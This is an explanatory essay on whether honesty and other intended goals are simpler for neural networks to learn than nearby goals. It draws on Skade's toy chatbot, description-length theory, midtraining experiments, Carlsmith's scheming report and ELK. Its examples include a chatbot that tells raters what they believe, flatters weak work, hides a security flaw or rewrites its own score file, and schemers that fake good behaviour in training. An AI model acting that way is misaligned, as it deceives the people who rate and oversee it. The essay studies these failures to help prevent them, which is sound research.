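# Is the goal we intend simpler than the goals next to it? Simplicity and the learning of human values

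## Why the same training can teach different goals

Developers usually train an AI system by showing it examples of good behaviour or scoring what it does, rather than by writing down the goals they want it to follow. A training algorithm adjusts the system's internal numbers until it copies the examples or its scores go up. The field of AI alignment studies how to make the result match what the developers meant. This is difficult partly because examples and scores are finite, so more than one goal will always fit them. A chatbot that scores well may have learned to answer honestly, or it may have learned to say whatever the person scoring it will believe. As long as that person is well informed, both goals earn the same scores.

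People often appeal to simplicity to predict which of the two the machine learns. Learning methods tend to produce simple rules rather than complicated ones, and "answer honestly" sounds simple. But people disagree about whether it is simpler, for a machine, than the rules next to it.

### A toy chatbot

The dispute is easiest to follow in a toy system. Simon Skade, who did alignment research from 2022 to 2025 and posts as Towards_Keeperhood, described one in January 2026 in *What Values May an AI Learn?*, the second part of the series "Advanced Intro to AI Alignment". His example is a chatbot with separate parts for proposing text, predicting people and judging proposals. A human rater rewards the chatbot for answers they like.

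Say a user asks for the capital of Australia. The actor, a part that has learned from old conversations what a chatbot might say next, proposes "Canberra". The world-model has learned from the same conversations to predict how users reply. To predict replies well, it may have to compute other things, such as whether the text is correct and what the user will think on reading it. The world-model represents all this as long lists of numbers, which no engineer can simply read off. The critic takes those lists as input and outputs a single number, the value score. If the score is high, the chatbot sends the text; otherwise, the actor proposes another answer.

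Then the rater reads the text, judges whether it looks harmless, helpful and honest, and gives it a numerical reward. Training changes the critic slightly so that its score for similar texts is closer to the rater's reward. Over many rounds, the critic learns to predict reward.

The chatbot outputs only texts that the critic gives a high value score, so it ends up pursuing whatever raises that score. Early in training this may be something crude. Skade suggests that the critic might begin by detecting whether the world-model predicts that the user will say "great" or "amazing". Later it can compute subtler things from the same lists of numbers. Training tends to favor rules that predict reward better and, among rules that predict it about equally well, the one that is simpler for a neural network to learn. That rule may not be the one a person would find simpler.

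As Skade says, present language models do not work like this, because they have no separate actor, world-model and critic. They also start from an enormous quantity of human writing, and so from human ways of reasoning, whereas the toy critic starts from nothing. Skade thinks this head start probably explains a good part of why current models are mostly nice, but is unsure how long it will last as developers add more reinforcement learning (training by reward). Conclusions about the toy critic therefore need further evidence before they can be applied to language models. The toy model is useful because its goal sits in one place, where we can ask what a given rule would require.

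### Rules that agree until they don't

Here are three rules the critic might learn. "Be honest" favours texts that match what the world-model represents as true. "Say what the rater believes" favours texts that match what the world-model represents the rater as believing. "Get a high score" favours whatever leads to the largest reward.

| Situation | "Be honest" | "Say what the rater believes" | "Get a high score" |
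|---|---|---|---|
| The rater asks for the capital of Australia, and knows it | Canberra | Canberra | Canberra |
| The rater asks the same thing, and wrongly thinks it is Sydney | Canberra | Sydney | Sydney |
| The rater shares a poem of their own, knows it is weak, and hopes for praise | It is weak | It is weak | It is lovely |
| The rater asks if a long program has a security flaw. The world-model represents one; the rater assumes there is none | There is a flaw | There is no flaw | There is no flaw |
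| The chatbot gains access to the file that stores its scores | Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone | Changes the scores |

With a competent rater, nearly all training cases look like the top row, where the rules are indistinguishable. The Sydney and poem cases come up occasionally. The last two may never come up, because a careful developer leaves out questions the raters can't check and keeps the chatbot away from the score file.

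The *intended concept* is the goal or rule the designer wants the system to learn, here "be honest". The others are *nearby concepts*, which score at least as well in training but recommend different actions elsewhere, usually *off-distribution*, in situations unlike those met in training. Skade is most concerned with one extreme case, the move from a system too weak to do much damage to one that could take over the world. Nobody can safely test how the system behaves after that move, so somebody has to predict it. The security-flaw question raises the same problem on a small scale. The rater cannot grade the answer, so the developer has to guess which rule the chatbot learned from the questions the rater could grade.

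"Equal or better" covers two situations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes goal misspecification, where the goal the developers supply is an imperfect proxy for the one they intend, from goal misgeneralisation, where a model draws the wrong general lesson from its training data. The Sydney case is misspecification because the rater marks down the true answer, and more scoring by the same rater only reinforces "Sydney". If the rater never made such a mistake, all the training data would be correct, but the chatbot might still learn to say what the rater believes. That would be misgeneralisation, and it could not be detected from the scores.

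### What breaks the tie

When two rules fit every training case, the cases are equally good evidence for both. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this point with the invented word "grue", which describes things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Every green emerald examined so far is as much evidence that emeralds are grue as that they are green. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) applies the example to AI safety. Behaviour is "saferous" if it is safe while a condition holds and dangerous otherwise, where the condition can be any that holds throughout training and stops holding once the system is in use. A set of safe training examples is then also a set of saferous ones, so a developer who trained on them could just as accurately say they had trained for saferousness.

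Nobody expects emeralds to turn out grue, but the reason has to come from somewhere other than the emeralds. In machine learning the corresponding term is *inductive bias*: whatever makes a learning method prefer one rule over another when both fit the training data. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives a clean example using curves. A polynomial of high order can pass through a set of points in a straight line in endlessly many ways, most of them wiggly. Wilson adds a penalty that grows with the order of each term,

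penalty = Σⱼ γʲ wⱼ², with γ > 1,

where wⱼ is the coefficient on xʲ. Suppose the data are the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). The line y = x fits them exactly, and so does the cubic y = x³ − 6x² + 12x − 6. With γ = 2 the line has a penalty of 2 and the cubic a penalty of 476, so the method picks the line. At x = 4, outside the data, the line gives 4 and the cubic gives 10. The three points had no bearing on that choice; the penalty settled it.

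Wilson calls this a soft bias because it ranks the possible curves without forbidding any of them, and argues that large neural networks have a soft bias towards simple solutions even without an explicit penalty for complexity. How to measure simplicity is a separate question. Simplicity is also only one kind of bias. When several solutions fit the training data equally well, which one a model learns can also depend on the text it was trained on earlier, as two experiments from 2026 show.

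In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small language model, Llama 3.1-8B, on different sets of synthetic documents. One set attributed certain cheese preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other attributed them to a liking for American things. The researchers then trained both copies on the same conversations, which expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Afterward, the first copy preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, while the second endorsed more pro-American positions on politics and culture. Since the conversations were identical, the difference came from the documents.

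*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested the same idea on a larger scale, and also tested whether the effect would survive contrary examples. Models chose one of five ships for a trading run, either by picking the cheapest crew (the "Coin" motive) or by following a set of rules (the "Charter"). Both motives led to the same ship in all 8,192 training examples. On new cases where they led to different ships, a model first trained on text about the Charter followed it 90% of the time, and one first trained on text about profit followed Coin 92% of the time. The researchers then replaced 164 of the training examples (2%) with cases where the motives led to different ships and the answer given matched the motive the model had not read about. Charter-following in the first model fell from 90% to 13%, and Coin-following in the second fell from 92% to 46%.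 When asked in ordinary chat, the Charter model still endorsed the Charter about as often as before.

The training method also mattered. When Baines and colleagues tested another model, reading about the Charter raised Charter-following by 34% if the model then learned by imitating the ambiguous examples. When it learned the same ambiguous task by reinforcement learning, without written reasoning, the difference was 8% and the model mostly chose Coin.

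The 2% result suggests that a few well-chosen examples can settle which goal a model learns, but developers can deliberately supply those examples only where they know the right answer. In the ships case they do, because the experimenters know which choice follows the Charter. In the chatbot's case, a deciding example is one that rewards the truth when the rater believes something else, and a rater cannot knowingly produce one about a mistake they are still making. A better-informed rater could, but some questions will be beyond that rater too, and for those the developer must again rely on inductive bias.

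### Optimism about generalization

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes both the hope and the worry about it in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021). He imagines an AI that does some job, such as making money, and also answers questions about what is going on in the world. The developer trains it to answer using questions that humans can answer reliably, with their answers as examples. The aim is for the AI to tell people everything it knows. If it bought a stock because it inferred from executives' meetings that a merger was coming, it should report the meetings and the merger, even though no human in the training process knew of either.

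The hope is that honest answering is natural to learn. There may be a simple way to translate the AI's model of the world into ordinary language. If so, training may find it, and the AI may keep using it on questions no human could have answered. Rohin Shah (2021), in *Alignment Newsletter #158*, explained the reasoning behind the phrase *optimism about generalization* in Christiano's title. Answering to the best of one's ability seems a far simpler way to reach the right answer than working out what a human would say, so one might expect training to produce it.

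An AI may also naturally learn to predict how a human would answer, especially if its job already requires it to predict humans. Such an AI already has the machinery for this, but might have to build new machinery to put its own knowledge into words. Christiano adds that if the training answers contain errors, predicting human answers would score better than reporting what the AI knows. Changing the scoring rule doesn't solve the problem, because the AI could learn to do whatever scores well under the new rule. It would then answer badly wherever people can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

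It is hard to say how many people hold the optimistic view. After about seven years of talking with machine-learning researchers, Christiano had the impression that a large fraction of the optimists among them expected to find some way to get honest generalization, and that many alignment researchers were very sceptical of the whole project. He placed himself between the two groups, mainly because he wanted to find the simplest case in which the problem is hard before concluding that it is hard.

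The optimistic view makes predictions. Shah describes a test that Christiano proposed, in which people who read only English would train a bilingual model to answer questions about the grammar and literal meaning of French sentences. They would then ask it about tone, such as whether the speaker sounds angry. If the optimistic view is right, the model should give its best reading of the tone, even though nobody trained it on such questions.

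The general question was still open in October 2026. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) treat alignment as the question of whether success on the requirements used in training extends to requirements the system has not encountered. They show how much independent evaluation is needed to establish alignment across the requirements that developers have managed to represent, but they list the question of when learning carries over to unseen requirements among the remaining challenges.

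### Three pairs of neighbours

The toy chatbot has several intended concepts worth wanting, and each has its own neighbour.

The goal of being honest is close to the goal of being believed. A critic could penalise text that departs from what the world-model represents as true, or from what the world-model represents the rater as believing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which AI systems that received feedback on their answers became better at persuading the people judging them, but no better at getting the answers right.

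The goal of doing what people want is close to the goal of winning their approval. Skade takes "what the human wants" to mean what the person would like if they knew all the consequences. Suppose a user asks the chatbot for a diet. A plan that promises quick results may please the rater more than the plan the user would choose after seeing how both turn out a year later, which is duller to read. The reward is given before anyone sees those results.

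One goal close to doing the task is pursuing something that merely accompanied the task in training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a well-known experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. For the chatbot, the reward itself accompanies the task most reliably, since training shapes the critic to predict reward. A critic that had learned to track reward directly would give its highest value to plans like the one in the table's last row, where the chatbot changes its own scores.

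## What "simpler" means, and how it trades against accuracy

In each of these pairs, it is easy to call either goal the simpler one, partly because "simple" has several meanings. A rule can be short to write down but slow to run, or long to spell out from scratch but short for a system that already has the right concepts. Simplicity also trades off against accuracy. With enough training data, a simpler rule will lose to one that fits the data slightly better.

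### Length in a language

A rule's *description length* is the number of bits needed to write it in a given language. In a programming language, the length of the shortest program for the rule is its *Kolmogorov complexity*, usually written K. A rule that answers "yes" to every even number has a low K. If a rule's answers to a million numbers were set by a million coin tosses, its K is almost certainly about a million bits, because no program does much better than listing the tosses.

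A *simplicity prior* gives shorter rules more weight before any data come in. In the standard version, each extra bit halves a rule's weight, so a rule ten bits shorter than its rival starts out favored by 2¹⁰ to one, or about a thousand to one.

Length depends on the language, though, and the *invariance theorem* limits by how much. For any two general-purpose programming languages there is a constant c such that, for every rule r,

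|K₁(r) − K₂(r)| ≤ c.

Endress (2023), in *In defense of epicycles*, gives the reason. A programmer can always write an emulator, a program in one language that runs programs written in another. Putting the emulator in front of a program translates it, so translation adds at most the emulator's length to the program.

People sometimes conclude that the choice of language hardly matters. That is fair when one rule is enormously longer than another. But the theorem bounds the change in each rule separately, and a comparison involves two rules. Say rule A is shorter than rule B by g bits in the first language. Moving to the second language can lengthen A by up to c and shorten B by up to c, so all we know is that

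K₂(B) − K₂(A) ≥ g − 2c.

A is shorter in both languages if g is greater than 2c, but the ranking can flip if g is less than 2c. Even with a 1,000-bit emulator, which would fit in a text message, the ranking could flip for any gap under 2,000 bits. In an example from Endress, a program that adds and one that multiplies can be equally long in a language with built-in commands for both operations. If the language has only addition, the multiplying program is longer because it must first build multiplication.

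Goodman's "grue" example shows that a change of language can reverse which of two hypotheses is shorter to state. In English, "emeralds are green" is shorter than "emeralds are green if examined before 2050 and otherwise blue", which is what it means for emeralds to be grue. In a language whose basic colour words are "grue" and "bleen" (blue if examined before 2050 and otherwise green), "emeralds are grue" is the shorter sentence, and "emeralds are green" becomes "emeralds are grue if examined before 2050 and otherwise bleen". Two dictionary entries are enough to translate between the languages, so c is small, but it is still larger than the gap between the sentences, which is about one entry.

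The same reversal can happen with "Be honest". It is the shorter rule in a language with a basic term for "true", but it may be the longer one in a language that has a basic term for "what the rater believes" and where "true" has to be defined from other terms.

### Length for a system that already has concepts

One way to choose the language is to start from what the learner already has. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* illustrates this with *Hamlet*. Written out in full, the play takes more than a million bits. A compressed file is shorter, if the reader has the program to unpack it. A one-line download command is shorter still, if the reader is online. For someone who knows the play by heart, the words "Text of Hamlet" are enough.

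The paper therefore proposes measuring a rule's length relative to everything the learner can consult, and proves a guarantee for an idealised learner that does this with unlimited computing time. The guarantee is that a rival can predict the data substantially better only if its code contains information about the data that the learner had no access to. This is a strong result about prediction, but it doesn't separate two goals that predict the same data equally well. Which of them is simpler still depends on what the learner had at the start.

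In the toy chatbot, the critic can use the world-model. If the world-model already represents whether a text is true, the critic doesn't have to define truth. It needs only a *pointer*, the extra information that picks out a concept in the world-model. The length of the pointer then matters, rather than the length of the concept.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith tries to estimate both in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training. He starts with how much of a model the concept takes up. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) devotes at most 1% of them to concepts as complex as honesty, and has at least 10,000 such concepts. Honesty then takes up at most about a million parameters, or a millionth of the model.

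The pointer should need far fewer parameters. If the world-model holds 2⁵⁰ concepts, about a quadrillion, each can have its own 50-bit label. At one parameter per bit, pointing to an average concept takes 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model. Carlsmith expects the details to be tricky, and the estimate assumes the world-model stores the concept as a single item, which may not be true of many human concepts.

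It is also unclear why a complex concept should need a longer pointer than a simple one. Carlsmith compares "pleasure" with "wabi-sabi", a Japanese ideal of beauty in imperfect and impermanent things. Wabi-sabi may take more parameters to represent, but once a model has both concepts, "go for that" seems about equally long for either. The lengths would differ if the model kept its concepts in a numbered list with the simple ones first. Pleasure might be number 15, which takes 4 binary digits, and wabi-sabi number 125,355, which takes 17. Nobody has shown that networks store concepts this way.

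### Parameters, weights and speed

Simplicity can also be measured by counting the parameters a network uses to do something, instead of translating what it does into a programming language. Carlsmith calls this parameter simplicity and mostly prefers it, because it removes the arbitrary choice of language and refers to something training actually has to work with. It also gives a reason why training would favour simple rules, since a rule that uses fewer parameters leaves more of them free for other things that raise the score.

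The size of the parameters is a separate measure. Developers usually train networks with *weight decay*, a small pull on every parameter, or weight, towards zero. The *weight norm* measures how large the weights are overall. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves a link between this measure and program length. If N(r) is the smallest possible sum of the p-th powers of the weights, for a network that computes rule r, then for very complex rules

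N(r) ≈ δᵖ × K(r) / log₂ K(r),

where δ is the smallest step by which a weight can differ from zero. The logarithm comes from where the non-zero weights are. When weights have fixed precision, the value of each one holds only a few bits, but its position among all the possible positions holds more, and the number of positions grows with the network.

Taken at face value, the formula gives about 50,000 non-zero weights for a rule of a million bits, and two or three more for a rule 50 bits longer. But the formula is exact only in the limit as K goes to infinity. For a rule of any particular length, the error could be much larger than three weights, so we can't use the theorem to rank two neighbouring goals whose lengths are that close. The theorem also covers only networks that apply the same layers repeatedly, and only the best possible solution, which training may not find.

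None of these measures includes running time. A program that picks a chess move by checking every possible continuation is short but would never finish, while a table of good openings is long but gives a move immediately. Running time matters in a network because each pass through its layers allows a limited number of steps.

Carlsmith weighs speed against simplicity for a schemer, a model that behaves well in training only because this serves some other goal later. A schemer might have a simpler goal, but it has to work out each time that it should behave. If that takes ten steps out of 10,000, it uses 0.1% of the computation. The simpler goal saves at most a millionth of the parameters, or 0.0001%. Carlsmith guesses that the slowdown matters more, but adds that both effects could easily be negligible compared with factors such as how early the developers stop training.

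The measures can also disagree about easy cases. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) scores a network by fitting polynomials to the function it computes, and counts a lower degree as simpler. By that measure, a straight line is about as simple as a function can be. A very short program can also round numbers down to the nearest ten, but the graph of that function is a staircase, which low-degree polynomials fit badly.

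### Calling a rule simple because it wins

People also sometimes call a rule simple when they mean only that the learning method is likely to find it, which causes a lot of confusion. Carlsmith calls this "trivial simplicity". If a murderer could be anyone in town, "the murderer is a man" is more likely at the outset than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog", and in this sense it is the simpler hypothesis. Any preference of the learning method then counts as a preference for simplicity, because if each rule is given a code of about log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability that training finds it, the most likely rules automatically have the shortest codes.

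If "simple" means "likely to be found by training", then the argument that training will find honesty because honesty is simple is circular. A substantive argument would have to measure the simplicity of honesty in some other way and show that training favours what scores well on that measure.

Philosophers have raised a similar objection to current explanations of why neural networks generalise. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, point out that the classical theory of machine learning justifies a preference for simple sets of rules. If a learner chooses from a sufficiently restricted set, its error on the training data will probably be close to its error on new data of the same kind, however complicated the individual rules are. Newer explanations appeal instead to the simplicity of the single rule that the network ends up with. Sterkenburg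 and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for that, and they think these explanations use the word "simplicity" in place of one.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* illustrates the limits of the classical theorem with an example in arithmetic modulo 19, where numbers wrap round to 0 after 18. The rule y = x fits the points (4, 4), (8, 8) and (11, 11), and so does the cubic y = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11). The first rule belongs to a set of 361 straight lines, and the second to a set of 361 cubics that share their two leading terms. Because the sets are the same size, the theorem gives the same guarantee for both rules. It also assumes that new cases come from the same source as the old ones, and the cases that distinguish honesty from neighbouring goals mostly don't.

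One defence of preferring simple rules is that patterns in the world tend to be simple, so the preference helps a learner predict. Carlsmith notes that this defence doesn't carry over well to goals, because unless some form of moral realism is true, there are no true goals for a simple guess to get right. If training does favour simple goals, the preference may carry over from learning facts, where it was useful.

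### Fifty bits against one mistake in a hundred

Suppose the rater gives yes-or-no labels and gets 1% wrong in a predictable way. The intended rule predicts every label except the mistakes, while the nearby rule predicts the mistakes too but takes 50 more bits to write down. Under the simplicity prior, the intended rule starts with odds of 2⁵⁰ to 1 in its favour, or about a quadrillion to one.

The learner can keep the intended rule in contention only by treating the mistakes as noise. It gives the rule's answer a probability of 99% and the other answer 1%. An outcome with probability p costs log₂(1/p) bits, so each ordinary label costs the intended rule 0.0145 bits and each mistake costs it 6.64 bits. On average that comes to

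0.99 × log₂(1/0.99) + 0.01 × log₂(1/0.01) ≈ 0.081 bits per label.

The nearby rule predicts every label with certainty, so it loses no bits. The intended rule loses an average of 0.081 bits per label, so its 50-bit lead is gone after about 620 labels, of which only about six are mistakes. After 1,000 labels the nearby rule is ahead by 31 bits, or odds of roughly two billion to one.

A more careful rater only delays this. If 0.1% of labels are wrong, the penalty falls to about 0.011 bits per label and the lead lasts for about 4,400 labels. If the rater makes no mistakes, neither rule is penalized and the odds stay at 2⁵⁰ however long training goes on. The odds also stay there if the mistakes are random, because the nearby rule can't predict them either and both rules receive the same penalty.

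If the lengths are reversed, the intended rule is 50 bits longer than the nearby rule. The invariance theorem doesn't rule out this reversal, because a gap of 50 bits is far smaller than 2c for almost any two real programming languages. The table shows the intended rule's lead in bits, which is negative where the nearby rule is ahead.

| Labels seen | Intended rule shorter, no mistakes | Intended rule shorter, 1% mistakes | Intended rule longer, no mistakes | Intended rule longer, 1% mistakes |
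|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | −50 | −50 |
| 100 | 50 | 42 | −50 | −58 |
| 620 | 50 | 0 | −50 | −100 |
| 10,000 | 50 | −758 | −50 | −858 |

The intended rule doesn't gain on the nearby rule in any column as more labels of the same kind accumulate, because it never predicts a label that the nearby rule misses. If the intended rule starts behind, perfect labels leave the gap unchanged and flawed labels widen it.

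Different data can help a great deal if it includes cases where the two rules disagree and the label follows the intended one. Even if the learner also allows the nearby rule 1% noise, each such label takes 6.64 bits to encode under that rule, so eight of them make up a deficit of 50 bits. As with the ships, a few such examples can be enough, provided somebody knows the right answers.

### How networks make the trade

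Neural networks may not behave like this idealised learner, but there is good evidence that they have some bias towards simple rules. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023, published in *Nature Communications* in 2025), Mingard, Rees and colleagues studied networks that answer yes or no to each of the 128 possible strings of seven bits. There are 2¹²⁸ possible rules for doing this, about 3 × 10³⁸. They gave the networks random weights 100 million times, recorded which rule each network computed, and measured the rule's complexity by how well its list of answers compressed. Before any training, the probability of a rule fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose.

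The researchers then weakened the bias by drawing the initial weights from a wider range. After training on 64 of the strings, networks with the weaker bias did much worse on the other 64 than those with the stronger bias when the correct rule was simple. When the rule was very complex, both kinds of network did badly. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the strength of the bias and the results changed with it.

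Even in the weakly biased networks, the simplest rules were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average rule. That wasn't enough, because the number of rules doubles with each extra bit of complexity, so a bias has to at least halve each rule's probability per bit to offset the growth. The same applies to goals. If the intended rule had 2⁵⁰ neighbours, each 50 bits longer, it would start out 2⁵⁰ times as likely as any one of them but only as likely as all of them combined.

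These were small networks and artificial rules. Musat looked for a similar link between random weights and short programs in networks that apply the same layers repeatedly. The results so far are largely negative. When each weight is drawn independently, a very wide network either almost never has a small weight norm or almost never outputs anything.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, directly tested how simplicity trades against accuracy. They scored rules as in the 50-bit example, adding a penalty for each label to the rule's length. They trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. Each image contained three clues: the digit's shape, its colour, and a watermark from a bank of random patterns. The colour was easy to use but unreliable. The watermark could predict the label better than the shape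 did, but only if the network had memorised the patterns.

To estimate the length of each rule, they trained a network on images where only one clue was informative, and added up its excess errors until it had learned the clue. They used these lengths to calculate how much data a network should need to switch from one clue to another. They then trained new networks on datasets of different sizes and checked which clue each relied on. Across all variations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

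More data helped when colour competed with shape, because shape predicted the labels better and, with enough data, this outweighed its extra length. But more data hurt when shape competed with the watermark. Networks relied on shape at intermediate amounts of data and then switched to the watermark, though a larger bank of patterns delayed the switch. This second case is the 50-bit example in a real network. The intended rule is shorter but the nearby rule fits better, so networks learn the intended rule only while data are scarce. Marty and colleagues point out that limiting the training data can therefore protect the intended rule.

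"Length" in this experiment means how slowly a network learns a clue when nothing competes with it. Ease of learning in isolation therefore predicts which clue wins in competition, but we still don't know from this which clues are easy. Real networks also switched from one clue to the other gradually rather than at a sharp point. The experimenters could separate colour from shape by shuffling one of them, but nobody has a training set in which truth varies while everything a rater might believe stays fixed.

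What is easy to learn also depends on the network's design. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) discusses evidence that changing the activation function, the small formula that each unit applies to its input, can strengthen or weaken the bias. It also describes harm from the bias, such as networks reproducing sharp edges in images poorly. Earlier training also matters. Marty and colleagues suggest that it shortens the description of complex rules, because the network has already learned some of their structure. A goal may therefore have a shorter description for a language model trained on many texts about it than for an untrained critic.

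### Why people misjudge what is simple

Without measurements, people rely on what seems simple to them. Skade warns against this and quotes at length from Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 essay "Anthropomorphic Optimism". The essay's main example is a belief some biologists held before 1966, that predators such as foxes would restrain their own breeding so as not to exhaust their prey. They reasoned that groups that held back would survive and send out colonists to replace groups that had crashed. It turned out to be close to mathematically impossible for selection between groups to be strong enough to produce this restraint.

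Michael J. Wade later created the necessary conditions in the laboratory. In Yudkowsky's account, Wade repeatedly selected groups of insects for low numbers, and the adults evolved to eat eggs and larvae, especially female larvae, rather than to breed less. Either behavior would have met Wade's criterion, but a biologist thinking about how to keep a population small is likely to think of restraint first. Yudkowsky argues that the earlier biologists had found a solution with their own minds and then expected evolution to find the same one.

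Skade draws the same lesson for training. A developer who rewards good answers may feel that doing the task as intended is the natural way to earn the reward, because that is the solution a person would think of first. The insect example doesn't show which solution a network would find, only that the one we thought of is no more likely because we thought of it.

Endress gives a reason to distrust the feeling even as a guide to formal simplicity. People notice symmetry in a figure more easily than a shape repeated side by side, even though making a mirror image takes an extra step. Animals quickly learn to associate a taste with sickness, or a sound with pain, but find it very hard to associate a taste with pain, even though the computation is the same. Seven-month-old babies pick up the pattern in "ledidi" and "wijeje", where the second syllable repeats, but adults fail to learn the equivalent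 pattern with nouns and verbs, although they can tell nouns from verbs. In each case the difficulty depends on the machinery the learner has for that kind of material.

Endress also doubts that human learners minimise description length. If they did, someone who heard a one-minute recording that repeats "dog" for the first half and "pig" for the second should store "dogdogdog" as a single word, and a longer word if the recording lasted two minutes. When people do choose the simpler explanation, they may do so because it is easier to hold in memory. A network works differently from a person, so how easily a person grasps "be honest" is weak evidence about how many bits it takes to write down, and weaker evidence about how soon a critic would learn it.

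## Honesty compared with saying what people will believe

We can work out what a critic would need to score a text for honesty and what it would need to score one for believability, rather than rely on intuition. Skade does this for the toy chatbot in *What Values May an AI Learn?*, but warns that what a real network learns may be a lot messier.

### Two comparisons inside the critic

A text is honest if it matches what the chatbot's world-model represents as true. To reward honesty, the critic therefore needs a comparison between the text and those representations. The world-model may already make that comparison to predict replies, in which case the critic can use it to lower the score when the mismatch is large. Skade calls this an honesty circuit, but doubts that a real critic would contain such a separate part.

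Replies depend even more directly on what the user believes, so the world-model probably compares the text with those beliefs too. The critic can use that mismatch with just as little computation, which would give it a believability circuit.

If the two circuits are about equally complex, training should favor the one that better predicts reward. In a made-up example, the chatbot sends 1,000 statements, and the rater gives each a reward of 1 if they believe it and 0 if they don't.

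| Statement | Number | Reward | Honesty circuit predicts | Believability circuit predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, and the rater believes it | 600 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| False, and the rater notices | 340 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| False, but the rater believes it | 40 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| True, but the rater thinks it is false | 20 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The honesty circuit makes 60 errors and the believability circuit makes none. Whenever the rater believes a false statement, the honesty circuit predicts a low reward but the actual reward is high, so training weakens that circuit. Skade concludes that the believability circuit would outcompete the honesty circuit, which might never form.

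The table overstates how well believability predicts reward, though, because the critic scores a text before the rater has read it and so must rely on the world-model's guess about what the rater believes. If that guess were wrong for 100 of the 1,000 statements, the believability circuit would make 100 errors, and honesty would predict reward better. This could happen early in training, when the world-model is still bad at predicting people.

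If an ideal world-model had no information about the rater's mistakes, its best prediction would be that the rater believes whatever is true, and the two circuits would give the same scores. So believability gains an advantage only from mistakes that the world-model can predict, and even a careful rater makes some of those.

I would put less weight on the claim that the two circuits are equally simple, because that depends on the chatbot's job. A system that predicts replies has to represent what people believe. A system that predicts something else might represent many facts but very little about its listeners, so it should be more likely to learn honesty.

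### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, consider an AI that protects a diamond by operating a vault full of sensors and moving parts. Its predictor takes in the camera feed and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. The AI searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people.

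Some of those sequences are bad. One might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake, or put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The video looks fine, so people approve. But to predict the video correctly, the predictor must have represented the swap or the picture somewhere in its computations. *Eliciting latent knowledge* is the problem of training an AI to report such facts.

The obvious approach is to give the predictor a second output, called the reporter, which answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers again train it only on questions that people can answer.

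Christiano and colleagues describe what the reporter might learn by treating both the predictor and the human as *Bayes nets*. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with probabilities for how each variable depends on the ones that point to it. The human's diagram might have a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in the robber's bag" and "out of the country". The predictor's might instead have a variable for each point in space that records what is there.

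A *direct translator* finds the diamond among those points and sets the human's variable to match. A *human simulator* uses the predicted video to work out what a person watching it would conclude. Both fill in the human's diagram, the translator with what the person should believe and the simulator with what the person would believe. These are the same in every training case. After a theft that nobody can see on camera, the translator's answer is that the diamond is gone, and the simulator's is that it is there.

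Better data helps up to a point. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then supply the correct answers. Suppose a hundred software flaws would let someone take over the camera. An onlooker who thinks of only three will probably miss the one the operator used, so a reporter that copies this onlooker would score badly. But a reporter that copies an extremely careful onlooker, who checks all hundred, would match the operator's answers and still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

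AI assistants could teach people some of that physics, so that the training answers would cover more attacks. But a reporter can still score perfectly by saying what the best-informed people available would conclude. Christiano and colleagues decided that data alone was not enough and that they needed some inductive bias towards the translator.

*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* argues that a reporter can act as a "human simulator" without trying to please anyone. If the training answers contain no mistakes, "work out the answer" looks like a simpler aim than "predict what a person would say", since predicting the person takes the same reasoning plus an extra step. But a reporter with the simpler aim might still reason from the video alone, much as a person would, because that is easier than finding the answer inside an enormous predictor. It would have learned to reason only from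 questions that people could answer, so it would miss the thefts that people miss.

I think this is right, and it weakens the optimistic argument from the start of the report. Honest answering may be the simplest aim, but the reporter also needs a way to get the answer. If extracting it from the predictor is complicated, a preference for simplicity can favour a reporter that aims to answer honestly but doesn't know about the theft.

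### Which reporter is shorter

There is a good argument that the translator is shorter than the human simulator. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how a person thinks about the world, including the relationships between concepts, plus a method of inference and a way to read the video. The translator only has to locate each human concept in the predictor. Developers could widen the gap by training a separate reporter for a single question, because a translator for that question needs only a few concepts, while the simulator still needs nearly the whole human model.

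Christiano and colleagues then give a counterexample. The simulator's length depends on the human, who doesn't become more complex as the predictor grows, but the translator's length depends on how far the predictor's variables are from human concepts, and nothing obvious limits that distance. For example, if the question is how many people are in the room, the translation is fairly short when the predictor represents rigid bodies. Each extra layer, such as molecules, atoms or fields, may make it longer.

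To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the human model takes a billion bits and contains 100,000 concepts, and a typical question involves ten of them.

| Bits to translate one concept | Translator for all concepts | Translator for one question | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 million | 500 | 1 billion |
| 100,000 | 10 billion | 1 million | 1 billion |
| 200 million | 20 trillion | 2 billion | 1 billion |

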